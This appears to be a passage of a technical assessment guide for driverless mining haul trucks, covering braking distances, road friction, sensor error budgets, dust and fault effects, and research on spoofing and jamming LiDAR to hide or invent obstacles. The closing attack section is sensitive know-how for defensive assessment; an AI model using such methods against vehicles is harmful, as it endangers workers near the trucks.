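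Tannant and Regensburg cite a 1989 test in which a 230-tonne Caterpillar 785 stopped in 67 m from about 60 km/h on a 9% downgrade, which gives m of about 0.30 in the formula. They also cite a 386-tonne Haulpak 830E that stopped in 84 m on a 10.4% downgrade, but they do not give its initial speed, so m cannot be calculated. In 2001 they could find no more recent published results for the larger trucks. Manufacturers and mines have done far more testing. *Ten Years Experience with Brake Testing of Large Mining Trucks* reports over 10,000 tests in British Columbia from 1969 onwards, all with loaded trucks on downgrades of 8 to 11%, so it is reasonable to ask a manufacturer for measured stops with the model in question.

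Those measurements are still needed for a truck that complies with ISO 3450, the international brake standard. The 1996 edition lets a dump truck of more than 32 tonnes take 65 m to stop from 40 km/h on a 9% downgrade, according to *Proposed New Formulae for Brake Testing and In-service Performance* by NSW DPI, the New South Wales mine safety regulator. This corresponds to an average m of only about 0.19 over the whole stop, including the time the brakes take to build up force. A truck that barely met this limit would need more than 70 m on the 10% ramp. *Brake Testing of Trackless Mobile Mining Machinery* (Ottermann, Burger and von Wielligh, 2005) describes the test as five stops from 50 km/h, or from the truck's top speed if that is lower, with 10 to 20 minutes between them. ISO has since replaced the 1996 edition with a new one (ISO, 2011), which it confirmed in 2022, so an assessment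 of a current truck should use the 2011 limits.

Steeper ramps need separate evidence. NSW Resources warned that the stopping formulas in the standards covered only slopes of 8 to 10%, and that a truck relying on its secondary (emergency) brakes could roll away at about 13.5%. NSW DPI proposed that in-service trucks should be able to decelerate at 0.6 m/s² or more on the steepest ramp they use. A truck that just meets this minimum would travel 103 m while braking to a stop from 40 km/h. NSW DPI's equations assume that the wheels do not skid, so meeting the minimum does not show how well a truck brakes on a slippery road.

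Heat also limits the braking distance. Kaufman and Ault recommended a maximum of 200 feet (61 m), based on more than 1,000 tests in British Columbia. Beyond that distance, hot brakes may begin to lose force. The 63 m stop with m = 0.2 exceeds this limit. The truck must also dissipate about a third more energy than in the 32 m stop, because it descends further while braking.

The delay before the brakes act is just as uncertain. MSHA uses 2.5 s for trucks over 200 tons, whereas Tannant and Regensburg quote an SAE figure of 4.5 s for a 180-tonne truck and warn that much larger trucks may take longer. At 40 km/h, a truck travels 22 m in the two-second difference. Automation removes the driver's reaction time (2.5 and 1.5 s in the two guides) but not the brake delay.

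### How much grip the road supplies

MSHA gives a friction coefficient of 0.50 to 0.80 for dry firm gravel and 0.30 to 0.60 for wet firm gravel, so a loaded truck's brakes usually reach their limit before its tyres do. For wet clay the range is 0.10 to 0.30, and at 0.10 a truck on a 10% ramp cannot stop. But Tannant and Regensburg list 0.45 for wet clay loam. Published values therefore can't establish whether a particular clay road is safe when wet, and somebody has to measure its friction.

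In *Safe Road System*, Tulloch and Stocker (2013) report thousands of friction measurements on 108 road surfaces at 18 Queensland mines. In each test, a light vehicle with anti-lock brakes made an emergency stop from about 35 km/h while an accelerometer recorded the deceleration. For haul trucks on level ground, they advise caution when the friction coefficient is below 0.45, and call 0.25 to 0.35 potentially hazardous and anything lower hazardous. These thresholds are useful for deciding when to slow the trucks, but a coefficient measured with a light vehicle may not hold for a 500-tonne truck on much larger tyres.

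Tulloch and Stocker cite an analysis by Queensland inspectors that identified watering as the primary cause of 46% of reported losses of control on slippery mine roads, and rain as a factor in 8%. In one of their audits, friction fell to an unsafe level where a water truck had slowed for a tight curve but kept spraying at the same rate. A single speed limit for the whole road would not account for a patch like that. Jarrot, whose employer sells a friction-testing app, writes in *Measuring friction on haul roads* that friction testing on mine sites is less common than one would expect.

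An empty truck may stop no better than a loaded one on such a surface. Brakes that supply m = 0.3 on a loaded Komatsu 930E could in principle supply about 0.7 on an empty one, which is less than half as heavy. Few wet roads offer that much grip, so the brakes can exceed the tyres' grip. This may be one reason several of the trucks that slid in the incident records were empty.

### Drifting out of the lane

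Steering errors grow differently from braking errors. If the front wheels are wrong by a small angle e, a truck with wheelbase L (the distance between its axles) turns at a rate of v tan e / L. Its heading error grows steadily with time t, and so does its sideways speed, so the sideways distance grows with the square of the time:

y = (v² tan e / 2L) × t²

With an assumed wheelbase of 6.5 m, a steering-angle error of one degree held for 3 s at 40 km/h moves the truck's rear axle about 1.5 m sideways. The truck then points about 5 degrees away from its lane, which puts the front axle about 2.1 m out. It is also moving sideways at 1 m/s, so the deviation keeps growing for a time even if a correction begins at 3 s.

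The usual guideline for lane width leaves half a truck's width clear on each side, and neighbouring lanes share the clearance between them. For a Caterpillar 797, which is 9.15 m wide, Tannant and Regensburg calculate a two-lane road width of 32 m. Two passing trucks would then be about 4.6 m apart, which leaves 2.3 m for each if both might drift. In the example, the front axle drifts 2.3 m in about 3.2 s.

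If a constant position bias already has the truck driving one metre too close to the other lane, the time falls from 3.2 to about 2.3 s. Without the bias, slowing to 30 km/h extends it to about 4.2 s. The guideline dates from 1965 and assumes human drivers, and Tannant and Regensburg themselves suggest that it may need review for larger trucks. An assessment should therefore use the lane widths in the AHS's own map.

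On a curve, braking and steering also draw on the same grip. In a simple model, the two forces act at right angles, and the square root of the sum of their squares cannot exceed the total grip available. A truck taking an unbanked curve of 61 m radius at 40 km/h uses a sideways friction coefficient of about 0.2. On a surface that offers 0.25 in total, this leaves only about 0.14 for braking, and the truck slides if it brakes harder. On a 10% downgrade, it therefore needs more than 150 m to stop, compared with about 42 m on a straight road of the same slope.

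### The error budget

The stopping formula becomes an error budget once the errors have terms of their own. For a stationary obstacle, the truck's sensors must detect it reliably at a range of at least

R = v(T + G) + v²/(2b) + B + C

G is the longest gap in detection, B is the distance bias (how much further away the obstacle appears than it is), and C is the space the truck should leave when it stops. The example below uses MSHA's 2.5 s for the brakes. The other inputs are assumptions: 0.5 s for sensing and computing, a 0.4 s detection gap, a 2 m distance bias and a final space of 5 m.

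| Distance needed (m) | 40 km/h, 10% ramp, m = 0.3 | 40 km/h, 10% ramp, m = 0.2 | 40 km/h, 12% ramp, m = 0.2 | 30 km/h, 10% ramp, m = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal delay, 3 s | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 25.0 |
| Detection gap, 0.4 s | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Distance bias | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Final space | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Braking | 31.6 | 63.2 | 79.2 | 35.6 |
| Detection range needed | 76 | 108 | 124 | 71 |

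A wet road changes only the braking term, but this leaves less distance to absorb any sensor error. Suppose the sensors reliably detect a vehicle at 100 m. At 40 km/h with m = 0.3, subtracting the normal delay, braking and final space leaves 30 m for errors, so the truck can tolerate a detection gap of 2.7 s if there are no other errors. With m = 0.2, the longer braking distance uses up all 30 m.

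The gradient affects braking distance less when grip is good. With a friction coefficient of m = 0.3, steepening the ramp from 10% to 12% adds less than 4 metres, compared with 16 metres when m = 0.2.

A slower truck has more distance left for sensor errors and takes longer to cover it. On the wet 10% ramp, slowing from 40 to 30 km/h leaves 34 m of the 100 m range for errors, which is enough for a detection gap of about 4 s. Slowing down does not reduce a distance bias, however, so a bias of several metres matters most where trucks work slowly and close together, such as at the excavator.

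The budget must use the detection range for the object that is hardest to detect among those the truck must stop for. For the 30 to 40 cm obstacles in Anti and colleagues' review, that range was 60 m. At 40 km/h on the 10% ramp with m = 0.3, the example truck would hit such an obstacle at about 16 km/h, even with no detection gap and no distance bias. To fit the whole budget into 60 m, it would have to slow to about 33 km/h, or 27 km/h with m = 0.2. For crests, Tannant and Regensburg recommend designing for an object only 15 cm high, to allow for a person lying on the road. Kaufman and Ault's rule that drivers must be able to see at least as far as they need to stop applies equally to sensors. A hill or pit wall can cut a sensor's range well below its value on an open road.

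The truck must allow much more distance for an oncoming vehicle. The truck in the first column takes about 8.7 s to stop after an obstacle comes within range, and a water cart approaching at 40 km/h without braking covers another 97 m in that time. If the truck knows the cart's position only from radio messages, it must also allow for errors in both vehicles' positions. A message that is one second old adds 11 m, the distance the cart has travelled since sending it.

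## Assessing dust, rain, dirt and faults in the obstacle sensors

The example truck in the error budget has to detect an obstacle at 76 m when travelling at 40 km/h on a dry 10% ramp. *A Detection and Tracking Method Based on Heterogeneous Multi-Sensor Fusion* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2022) measured how far away a driverless truck with LiDAR and radar could detect objects in an open pit. The system detected trucks at 250 m and cars at 200 m, and tracked both steadily within 150 m. It first detected a 40 cm stone at 83.7 m and a 30 cm high gravel pile at 73.8 m.

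These first detections overstate the useful range, because the system then lost both objects intermittently. It detected the stone in every frame only within 63 m, and the gravel pile only within 53 m. It missed up to 15 of the 240 frames of the gravel pile, or about 6%, but all the misses came in the 75 frames before the truck reached 53 m, where it missed up to one frame in five. An assessor should therefore compare the error budget with the range of unbroken detection, which is shorter than 76 m for both objects.

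Even a detection range of 150 m can be too short when the other vehicle is moving. A water cart approaching at 40 km/h covers 97 m while the example truck stops, so the truck has to detect it about 173 m away.

The tests did not include people on foot, because the mine does not allow them in during operations. The tests also provide little evidence about distance bias. Liu and colleagues report position errors below 0.5 m, but they compared each measurement with the average of the system's own measurements. If the system had placed every stone 2 m too far away, the error would have cancelled out.

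### How dust, rain and sunlight affect LiDAR

Dust scatters some of a laser pulse back to the sensor and weakens the part that travels on. The first effect can create a phantom obstacle, and the second can hide a real one. The transmittance of a dust cloud is the fraction of light that gets through it:

T = e^(−kd)

Here d is the thickness of the cloud and k increases with the concentration of dust. Phillips, Guenther and McAree (2017), in *When the Dust Settles*, found that dust began to affect a commercial LiDAR when transmittance fell below 71 to 74%, although the threshold varied considerably with conditions. The sensor could still measure the distance to a dull target at 6% transmittance, and to a retroreflective one, such as a strip on a safety vest, at 2%. By the formula, reducing transmittance to 6% takes between eight and nine times as much dust as reducing it to 72%. Between those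 limits, the LiDAR may report the dust, the target or both.

Phillips and colleagues also found that the false readings come from the front edge of the cloud rather than random points, so a cloud can look like a solid surface. *Hybrid Aerial-Ground Vehicle Autonomy in GPS-denied Environments* (2024) describes a tunnel test in which dust looked like a wall in the LiDAR data, and the vehicle kept trying to avoid a cloud that stayed the same distance ahead. Liu and colleagues found that, on haul roads, the dust a vehicle raises merges with it in the data. The vehicle then looks larger than it is, which can trigger false braking. A truck following behind also measures too short a distance, because the cloud begins closer than the vehicle does.

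Dust interferes most with detection when it is close to the sensor. *Modelling of LIDAR sensor disturbances by solid airborne particles* (2021) describes a garage test of two automotive LiDARs with a dust cloud at 6 m, a car at 16 m and a truck at 40 m. Both vehicles remained detectable through thin dust, but dense dust hid them completely. The light scattered back from the cloud weakened as the cloud moved further from the sensor. A longer following distance should therefore help, as long as the dust has time to settle or blow away.

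The LiDAR's echo setting also affects how much dust appears in the data. One pulse can produce several echoes, and many LiDARs let the user choose which to keep. Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues (2026), in *Autoware in Construction*, compared two settings on a large construction dump truck. Nearby dust dominated the data when the LiDAR kept the strongest echo, but the ground and the objects behind the dust showed up better when it kept the last one. Keeping the last echo helps only if some light reaches the object and returns; otherwise, the last echo also comes from the dust.

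Raindrops and fog scatter laser light in much the same way, and a wet road can reflect light away from the sensor, leaving gaps in the ground data. Sunlight adds background light that can mask a weak echo. Hughes (2022), in *The use of lasers and other technology to improve level crossing safety*, lists the sun among the problems for fixed LiDAR scanners on Rio Tinto's driverless railway, along with dust, vegetation, wildlife and reflective boom barriers. Hughes gives no error rates, and a scanner beside a railway is not exposed to a truck's vibration or dust.

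### Filtering out dust without losing obstacles

Software can delete dust returns before it looks for obstacles. *Design of Dust-Filtering Algorithms for LiDAR Sensors Using Intensity and Range Information* (Afzalaghaeinaeini, Seo and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that first selects weak returns and then deletes those with few neighbours, because dust returns tend to be weak and scattered. Returns from a small, dark rock at long range can also be weak and scattered, so the filter may delete them too.

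*Dust Filtering in LIDAR Point Clouds Using Deep Learning for Mining Applications* (Cavieres, Cruz and Ruiz-del-Solar, 2025) compared an older filter of this kind, LIDROR, with neural networks. In the most realistic test, a small robot carried a LiDAR across a dry field while an air blower raised dust. The best network deleted 97% of the dust returns (recall 0.97), but 30% of the returns it deleted were not dust (precision 0.70). For every 100 dust returns in the data, it therefore also deleted about 42 returns from real surfaces (97/0.70 − 97).

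LIDROR had a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.18. For every 100 dust returns, it removed 98, along with about 446 returns that were not dust. A supplier that reported only how much dust its filter removed could make LIDROR look like the better choice.

However, the comparison may be unfair to LIDROR. If the published settings are in metres, the filter looked for neighbours within about 1 mm of a return 20 m away, where adjacent laser beams are about 12 cm apart. Hardly any return would have had a neighbour that close, so the filter would have deleted nearly every weak return.

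The average accuracies that Cavieres and colleagues report imply that the network deleted roughly 1% of all real returns, and LIDROR about 20%. The deleted returns probably come mostly from objects that resemble dust, so even a 1% loss could matter. If the losses were random, losing 1% would be harmless, since most obstacles return several points. With the settings in this test, LIDROR kept a weak return only if it counted at least four points nearby, so if dust hid most of a person and left three weak returns, the filter would delete all three.

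Otsuki and colleagues had better results with a simple brightness threshold. Cones and a mannequin behind a dense cloud still gave strong returns, so the filter could remove the dust and keep them. Ground behind the dust gave weak returns, and a rock of the same material might too, so the test needs a dull rock as well as a mannequin. Otsuki and colleagues set a separate threshold for each sensor because they found that brightness scales differ between LiDAR models. A mine that replaces a LiDAR with another model has to check the threshold again.

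The filter can also perform worse at a new site. When Cavieres and colleagues trained their networks on recordings from a laboratory and a courtyard and tested them in the field, the best precision was 0.60 with a correction for the robot's own movement and 0.64 without it. Training in the field raised these figures to 0.70 and 0.72 respectively. In one of the courtyard datasets, the best precision was 0.44. They had not yet tested the filter on haul trucks, and they counted sensor returns rather than rocks or people. An assessor needs recordings from the truck, processed with and without the filter, and a count of the real obstacles that the filter removed.

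### Rough ground, ramps and blind spots

After dust is removed from the sensor data, the software still has to separate obstacles from the road. Otsuki and colleagues found that on rough ground, one set of height and slope thresholds classified bumps as obstacles, while another classified small rocks as ground. A newer method, GSeg3D, separated a mannequin, a vehicle and vegetation from uneven ground, where the standard filter misclassified parts of them. Correct separation is not enough to decide what the truck should do, because a vehicle may be able to cross a rut 30 cm deep but should avoid a rock 30 cm high, as Otsuki and colleagues point out. Liu and colleagues' system had difficulty telling stones from small mounds.

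Banks of earth at road edges and dumping points are a particular problem. *Scenario Engineering for Autonomous Transportation* (2024) notes that they are made of the same material as the road and lack a distinct boundary. Objects can also block the laser and leave holes in the data, which *Research on typical point cloud defect patterns and remediation methods* identifies as a threat to detecting both the bank and the road surface at dumping areas. Bickson (2022) classifies 54 US haul truck accidents from 2005 to 2021, of which 21 involved a bank, 12 a dumping point, and 13 pedestrians or other vehicles. These figures are not specific to driverless trucks, but they show that a test limited to people and vehicles would leave out much of the danger.

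Ramps can also cause radar errors. A level beam from a bumper 1.2 m high hits the surface of a 10% ramp about 12 m beyond the ramp's foot. If the software treats the echo as an object, it reports a phantom obstacle, but if it discards echoes from that area, it may miss a rock lying there. A ramp echo should recur at the same place on every trip, so comparing several trips can reveal it.

### Radar in dust and behind the truck

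Radar is the natural backup when dust blocks the LiDAR. When Liu and colleagues' software detects dense dust, it gives more weight to radar and to an object's speed, and it stops requiring the two sensors to agree. A small, stationary rock scores low on both speed and size, so its confidence score will probably take longer to reach the level at which the truck reacts. Liu and colleagues do not give a detection range for the stone or the gravel pile in dust.

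Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Non-Line-of-Sight Perception Method for Autonomous Haul Trucks in Open-Pit Mines* that metal structures and uneven ground cause multipath interference in radar, in which an echo reaches the sensor by an indirect route. The extra distance makes an object seem further away or creates a false second object. In the data, such an echo may jump or vanish as the truck moves, while the LiDAR shows nothing at the same position.

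The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) tested radars behind large trucks long before most mines had driverless ones. Ruff (2001), in *Application of Radar to Detect Pedestrian Workers Near Mining Equipment*, tried five systems on a truck with a capacity of 50 tons. Their reliable detection range for a standing person was between 7 and 15 m. Ruff also mounted two of them on a Caterpillar 793B with a capacity of 240 tons. The range of one fell from 12 to 6 m because it sat higher and had to point downwards, and a person close to the truck could walk under its beam. The detection zone of the other was too small to be effective on this truck. Depending on the system, false alarms came from the truck's tyres, its overhanging bed, lurching, and possibly the ground.

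A later trial followed a 793B through seven days of normal work at a copper mine in Arizona. Ruff (2006), in *Evaluation of a radar-based proximity warning system for off-highway dump trucks*, recorded 580 alarms during 618 reverse movements. Of these, 18% were false, caused by things like ruts and small rocks, and 42% were nuisance alarms for objects the driver already knew about. Drivers often disabled the sound. A driverless truck that stopped for every alarm would have made about 49 unnecessary stops a day.

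Ruff recorded no missed alarms, but counted an object as missed only if it was inside the radar's detection area. That area did not include the space around the rear tyres. To stop the tyres from triggering alarms, the researchers had adjusted the radar to ignore them, and it then did not detect a person within 3 m of the rear axle.

The radar's outer limit was also short. It detected a person up to 7.6 m from the axle, or about 5.8 m from the back of the tyres. At its top reversing speed of 11 km/h, the truck covers that 5.8 m in 1.9 s, less than the 2.5 s that MSHA allows for the brakes of such a truck to act. With the total delay of 3 s from the error budget, even a truck on level ground would have to reverse at about 6 km/h or less to stop in time. These are old radars, designed to warn a driver, and their ranges do not apply to current driverless trucks. But any rear sensor has to fit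 around the same tyres and bed, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick's finding that obstacle detection works poorly in reverse suggests that the problem persists.

The measured distance error depends on the test object. Girman, Jobes and Zhang, in *Validation of Targets for Use in Evaluating Haul Truck Collision Warning*, drove a radar-equipped truck towards four targets. The average distance error was 1.08 m for a real pickup truck, 1.69 m for an inflatable one and 0.92 m for a wooden frame with a flat metal front. The metal front reflected radar especially well, so testing with only this target would make the radar look more accurate than it is.

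### Cameras in darkness, glare and fog

Darkness removes contrast from a camera image, glare saturates part of it, and vibration blurs it. All three mostly cause missed obstacles, although a reflection or shadow can also be mistaken for an obstacle. Anti and colleagues cite a detector adapted to dark mine images that reached a mean average precision of 71.9%, only 4.4 percentage points above the standard version. This score combines missed and false detections across object types, so it does not measure how far away the detector would find a person.

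In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) measured performance by distance, but on road scenes. They ran five camera-based detectors in 2,028 simulated scenarios in which a car approached a stop sign at 48 km/h. The car needed 25.55 m to stop on a dry road, so the researchers required a mean confidence of at least 0.75 by that distance from the sign. The detectors met this requirement comfortably in clear weather with nothing in the way. The table gives some cases where they did not.

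| Simulated scene | Mean confidence at 25.55 m |
|---|---|
| Parked ambulance partly hiding the sign, clear weather | about 0 |
| Same ambulance, heavy rain | 0.05 |
| Tree partly hiding the sign, heavy rain, fog and low sun | 0.70 |
| Altered sign, clear weather | 0.40 |
| Altered sign, sun ahead | 0.40 |
| Altered sign, dense fog and low sun | 0.02 |

Fog and low light were the most damaging weather conditions overall, but these cases suggest that an obstructed view can matter more than rain. With the ambulance blocking the view, the detectors reached the required confidence at about 13.5 m in clear weather and 11 to 12 m in heavy rain. The result for glare is weak evidence because the simulated sun was 10 degrees below the horizon, a setting the paper treats as night elsewhere.

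Vassilev and colleagues also made two runs with a real car, with a person standing partly in front of the sign. At 16 km/h, mean confidence dropped from about 0.85 to 0.15 when the car was 10 m away, and recovered at about 7 m. The driver was slowing down, so the period of low confidence probably lasted one to two seconds, compared with 0.4 s in the example error budget. At 40 km/h, all five detectors missed the sign at the stopping distance of 19 m, so comparing their results would not have exposed the error. All five had learned from the same images and may well share blind spots.

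An assessor can use the same method at a mine by plotting a detector's confidence against distance for a person or a rock and checking whether the confidence drops again after the first detection. The numbers above don't apply directly there, because the truck follows a permission line instead of stop signs and may not use cameras to detect obstacles.

### Training and test data from mines

A detector trained on road data may not recognise objects in a pit. Otsuki and colleagues cite a standard LiDAR model that detects cars, trucks, buses, bicycles and pedestrians, but not rocks, earth banks or excavators. They consider *AutoMine* (2022) one of the most relevant public datasets because it includes recordings from mining trucks. Most off-road recordings come from smaller vehicles, whose sensors sit lower and have different blind spots.

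*UnsOcc* (2026) uses 135 sequences from several Chinese open-pit mines, recorded by day and night and in rain, snow and dust. They average 55 frames each, or about 7,400 in total. These frames are useful for comparing detectors, but there are too few to establish that a detector rarely misses an unusual object in a particular kind of weather. The LiDAR was at the front of the vehicle, so the data also cannot be used to assess how well a truck detects objects when reversing.

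Simulation can supply more cases. *UnsDrive* (2026) tests driving software in MineLoop, a simulated open-pit mine. Some tests are closed-loop, meaning that the truck's actions change what it senses next. The driving score includes progress along the route and penalties for errors. Such a score can show whether a missed obstacle leads to a crash, but only if the simulated dust and sensors behave like the real ones.

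### Dirt, misalignment and late data

The hardware can also go wrong in clear weather. The table lists typical errors and the signs to look for in recorded data.

| Fault | Likely error | Sign in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Mud on the sensor | Missed obstacle, or a phantom very close to the truck | A gap or blur that stays at the same angle as the truck turns |
| Misaligned sensor | Obstacle in the wrong place | Two sensors place the same object differently, with a gap that grows with distance |
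| Vibration | Blurred or distorted obstacle | Errors that increase on rough road |
| Late data | Obstacle seems too far away | Old time stamps, and an error that grows with speed |
| Frozen data | Missed obstacle, or one that seems too far away | Identical readings while the truck is moving |

Sensors can become misaligned before a truck's first trip. Large trucks often arrive at a site in pieces, and workers may remove or reposition the sensors during assembly. Otsuki and colleagues warn that the usual calibration methods assume flat ground and overlapping views, which a site may not have. A sensor that points one degree to the side places an obstacle 60 m away about 1 m from its true position. That error can make a rock in the truck's path appear to be outside it, or stop the software from matching a radar echo with the same object in the LiDAR data.

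Some delay is normal. In Liu and colleagues' system, processing the LiDAR data took about 90 ms and combining it with radar another 30 ms. A truck at 40 km/h travels 1.3 m in those 120 ms. Software can correct for a known delay, but these figures are averages, and the error budget has to allow for the longest delay. If the data freezes for a full second at that speed, the truck is 11 m closer to the obstacle than its sensors indicate.

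A working sensor is also useless if nothing acts on its output. In 2003, a haul truck with a driver ran over a van that had stopped in front of it, killing two workers. The truck had cameras at the front and rear, but Ruff reports that the system was in standby and the monitor showed no picture. On a driverless truck, an assessor can test for the equivalent failure by covering or disconnecting each sensor and seeing whether the truck reacts.

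### What to ask the supplier for

The most useful evidence is a table of unbroken detection ranges for each type of object, direction of travel and kind of weather in which the truck may operate. The objects should include a standing person, a person lying down, a light vehicle, a dull rock of the smallest size the truck must stop for, and an earth bank. For dust, the supplier should state the measured transmittance and where the cloud was, since "dusty" could mean anything from a slight haze to a cloud that hides a truck.

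The tests must use the same truck model and sensor positions as the mine. *Recommendations For Testing Radar-Based Collision Warning Systems On Heavy Equipment* (Ruff, 2002) lists the object's size, shape and material, antenna height and relative motion among the factors that affect radar. For reversing, the supplier should map the area around the rear tyres and mark every spot where the truck would fail to detect a person. The supplier should report detection ranges together with the share of frames missed, the longest gap in detection, the distance error against an independent measurement, and the number of false stops under the same settings.

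The mine can then turn each range into a speed limit. With the example delays and errors, a truck that detects a 40 cm stone continuously from 63 m away can descend a dry 10% ramp at up to about 34 km/h. If dust halves that range, the limit falls to about 19 km/h.

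## Assessing deliberate interference with LiDAR, radar and cameras

A supplier's table of detection ranges covers dust, rain and dirt, but not deliberate attempts to make the truck miss a vehicle or stop for an obstacle that isn't there. Researchers have studied such attacks mostly on road cars, on stationary sensors and in simulators. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of driverless vehicles. It traces each type of attack from the sensor to the vehicle's movement and lists the conditions the attack depends on. An assessor can check those conditions against a particular truck and mine.

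### Four effects and two routes

An attack can make the truck detect an object that isn't there, miss a real one or misjudge an object's position. It can also slow down the computer that processes the sensor data. The attacker can use a false signal or a physical object that the sensor misreads.

| Effect | False light or radio signal | Shaped or patterned object |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an object | A pulse arrives when an echo could, so the sensor measures a distance to nothing | A mirror returns the echo of something elsewhere, or a camera model takes a pattern for an object |
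| Hiding an object | False pulses replace the true echoes | The surface deflects the beam, or the detection model does not recognise the shape |
| Shifting an object | The false echo arrives earlier or later than the true one | A reflective patch changes the distance or angle that a radar measures |
| Slowing the computer | False points give the software more to process | A pattern keeps a camera model working on one image |

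A false signal has to match the sensor's wavelength and keep entering its receiver as the truck moves. Putting a false LiDAR point in a chosen place also requires precise timing, since an error of ten billionths of a second moves the point by 1.5 m. A physical object needs no timing or aiming, but it has to be in place before the truck arrives and may work only from certain distances and directions.

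### False objects in LiDAR data

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tried to make Baidu's Apollo driving software report an obstacle about 5 m in front of a car. Firing false pulses at the sensor, a 16-laser VLP-16 LiDAR, was not enough, probably because the pulses covered only 8 degrees of its view, too little to resemble a nearby obstacle. Cao and colleagues then measured which false points they could produce and searched within those limits for arrangements that would mislead the detection model. The best search method succeeded about 75% of the time.

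That search required full knowledge of the model. The 75% figure comes from changing the model's input in software, not from pointing a laser at a moving car. In Apollo's simulator, the false obstacles made a moving car brake hard and kept another from setting off at a traffic light.

*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes a LiDAR attack that requires no knowledge of the detection model and uses at most 200 false points. A real car just ahead returns about 2,000 points. The attack can use fewer because a detection model must also recognise vehicles that are far away or partly hidden, which return far fewer points.

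Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) studied nine LiDAR models from up to 10 m away in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*. On the VLP-16, they could place more than 6,000 false points across more than 80 degrees, enough to imitate the shape of a nearby car without exploiting any weakness in the detection model. None of the six other sensors in this comparison allowed such precise control.

Cao and colleagues expected their result to extend to a 64-laser model of similar design, which matters for haul trucks because the unit that Caterpillar describes also has 64 lasers. But Sato and colleagues found that the attack did not carry over even to a 32-laser model from the same manufacturer. That model fires two lasers at once, so false points appear in pairs at the same distance and the attacker cannot draw a chosen shape.

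Many newer LiDARs also randomise the interval between pulses, which manufacturers introduced to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other. An attacker must predict the timing of the next pulse to place a false point accurately. Sato and colleagues measured five models with this feature and found that the standard deviation of the resulting distance error ranged from 1.5 to 110 m.

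They then added these errors to false vehicles in simulated road scenes. Five detectors reported the false vehicle in 80 to 100% of cases without random timing, but their average rates fell to between 16 and 34% with it. Training data mattered at least as much. One detector design had an average rate of 10% after training on Apollo's data and 100% after training on nuScenes, a public road dataset. The nuScenes version could report a vehicle from as few as ten points. A haul truck detector that has to find small rocks from a few points might be just as easy to trigger, though this is an inference.

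### Hiding real objects from LiDAR

*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes the Physical Removal Attack, which uses a laser to make a real obstacle seem closer than the LiDAR's minimum range, so that the sensor discards the obstacle's points. Researchers demonstrated it from up to 10 m on a vehicle moving at up to 5 km/h. *Navigating Threats* (2024) reports a related attack, PLA-LiDAR, which used thousands of false points to hide or create objects while attacker and victim drove at similar speeds. In both attacks, the attacker must know when the next pulse is coming, so random pulse timing defeats them.

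Sato and colleagues found a cruder method that does not need this knowledge. The attacker floods the LiDAR with more pulses than the sensor emits, so nearly every measurement picks up a false one. The points on a real object scatter to random distances, and the detector finds no shape. In a test with a stationary LiDAR, the method hid five real cars from Apollo's detector for over ten seconds, with a 100% success rate. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) explains that software struggles to repair such data because the points are close to random noise and no longer contain the shape of the scene.

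Random timing reduced the success of attacks that hide real objects by 35% on average. Pulse fingerprinting, in which the LiDAR accepts only echoes that match its own pulse pattern, reduced it by 63%. It reduced the success of attacks that create false objects by only 3%, because the hundred or so false points that still got past it were often enough for a detector to report a vehicle. A supplier who says that a LiDAR "resists spoofing" therefore needs to say whether it resists attacks that hide objects, attacks that create them, or both.

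### Tests at driving speed

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, February 2025) presented the first such tests at normal driving speeds. A car with a LiDAR on its roof approached a person standing 2 m beside the lane, while an attack laser at the roadside automatically tracked the LiDAR from up to 110 m away. The tests used two sensors, the Livox Horizon, which has random timing, and the Hesai AT128, which has pulse fingerprinting. Attacking the AT128 required some knowledge of how it scans. The table gives the share of measurements in which the detector missed the person, with the attack at 60 km/h and without an attack.

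| Distance to the person | Horizon, attack | Horizon, no attack | AT128, attack | AT128, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |

The Horizon result is strong, and driving faster did not weaken it. The AT128 result is strong only at longer distances. Between 20 and 30 m, the detector missed the person just as often without an attack, so the 50% figure is not evidence that the attack worked at that range.

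Sato and colleagues chose 20 m as the critical distance because a car needs about that distance to brake from 60 km/h. The example haul truck has to detect a person at 76 m when descending a dry 10% ramp at 40 km/h, which is farther than any distance in the table. An attack on the truck could also end much sooner and still cause a collision. If the person reappeared in the data at 40 m, the truck would hit them at about 35 km/h.

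These rates are shares of individual measurements, so they don't give the chance that an attack hides a person throughout the truck's approach. Suppose the truck could normally detect a person at 100 m. At 40 km/h it would reach 76 m in about 2.2 s, during which a LiDAR turning ten times a second makes 22 sweeps. If an attack hid the person in 96% of sweeps, independently of each other, it would hide them in all 22 only about 41% of the time. But a filter against phantom obstacles can make a hiding attack easier. If the software required two detections in a row, as it might to avoid braking for dust, the chance of it missing the person over the same distance would rise to about 97%.

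In the 60 km/h tests, the LiDAR data did not control the car. Sato and colleagues ran closed-loop tests, in which it did, only at low speed. They used a small driverless vehicle with the open-source driving software Autoware and an older LiDAR without random timing. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 m before an inflatable car. When the attack hid the inflatable car, the vehicle drove into it at no more than 5 km/h. When the attack created a false wall, the vehicle stopped from 15 km/h and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. The software in these tests grouped neighbouring points into objects by distance, without a learned model, so a haul truck without neural networks is not automatically safe from these attacks.

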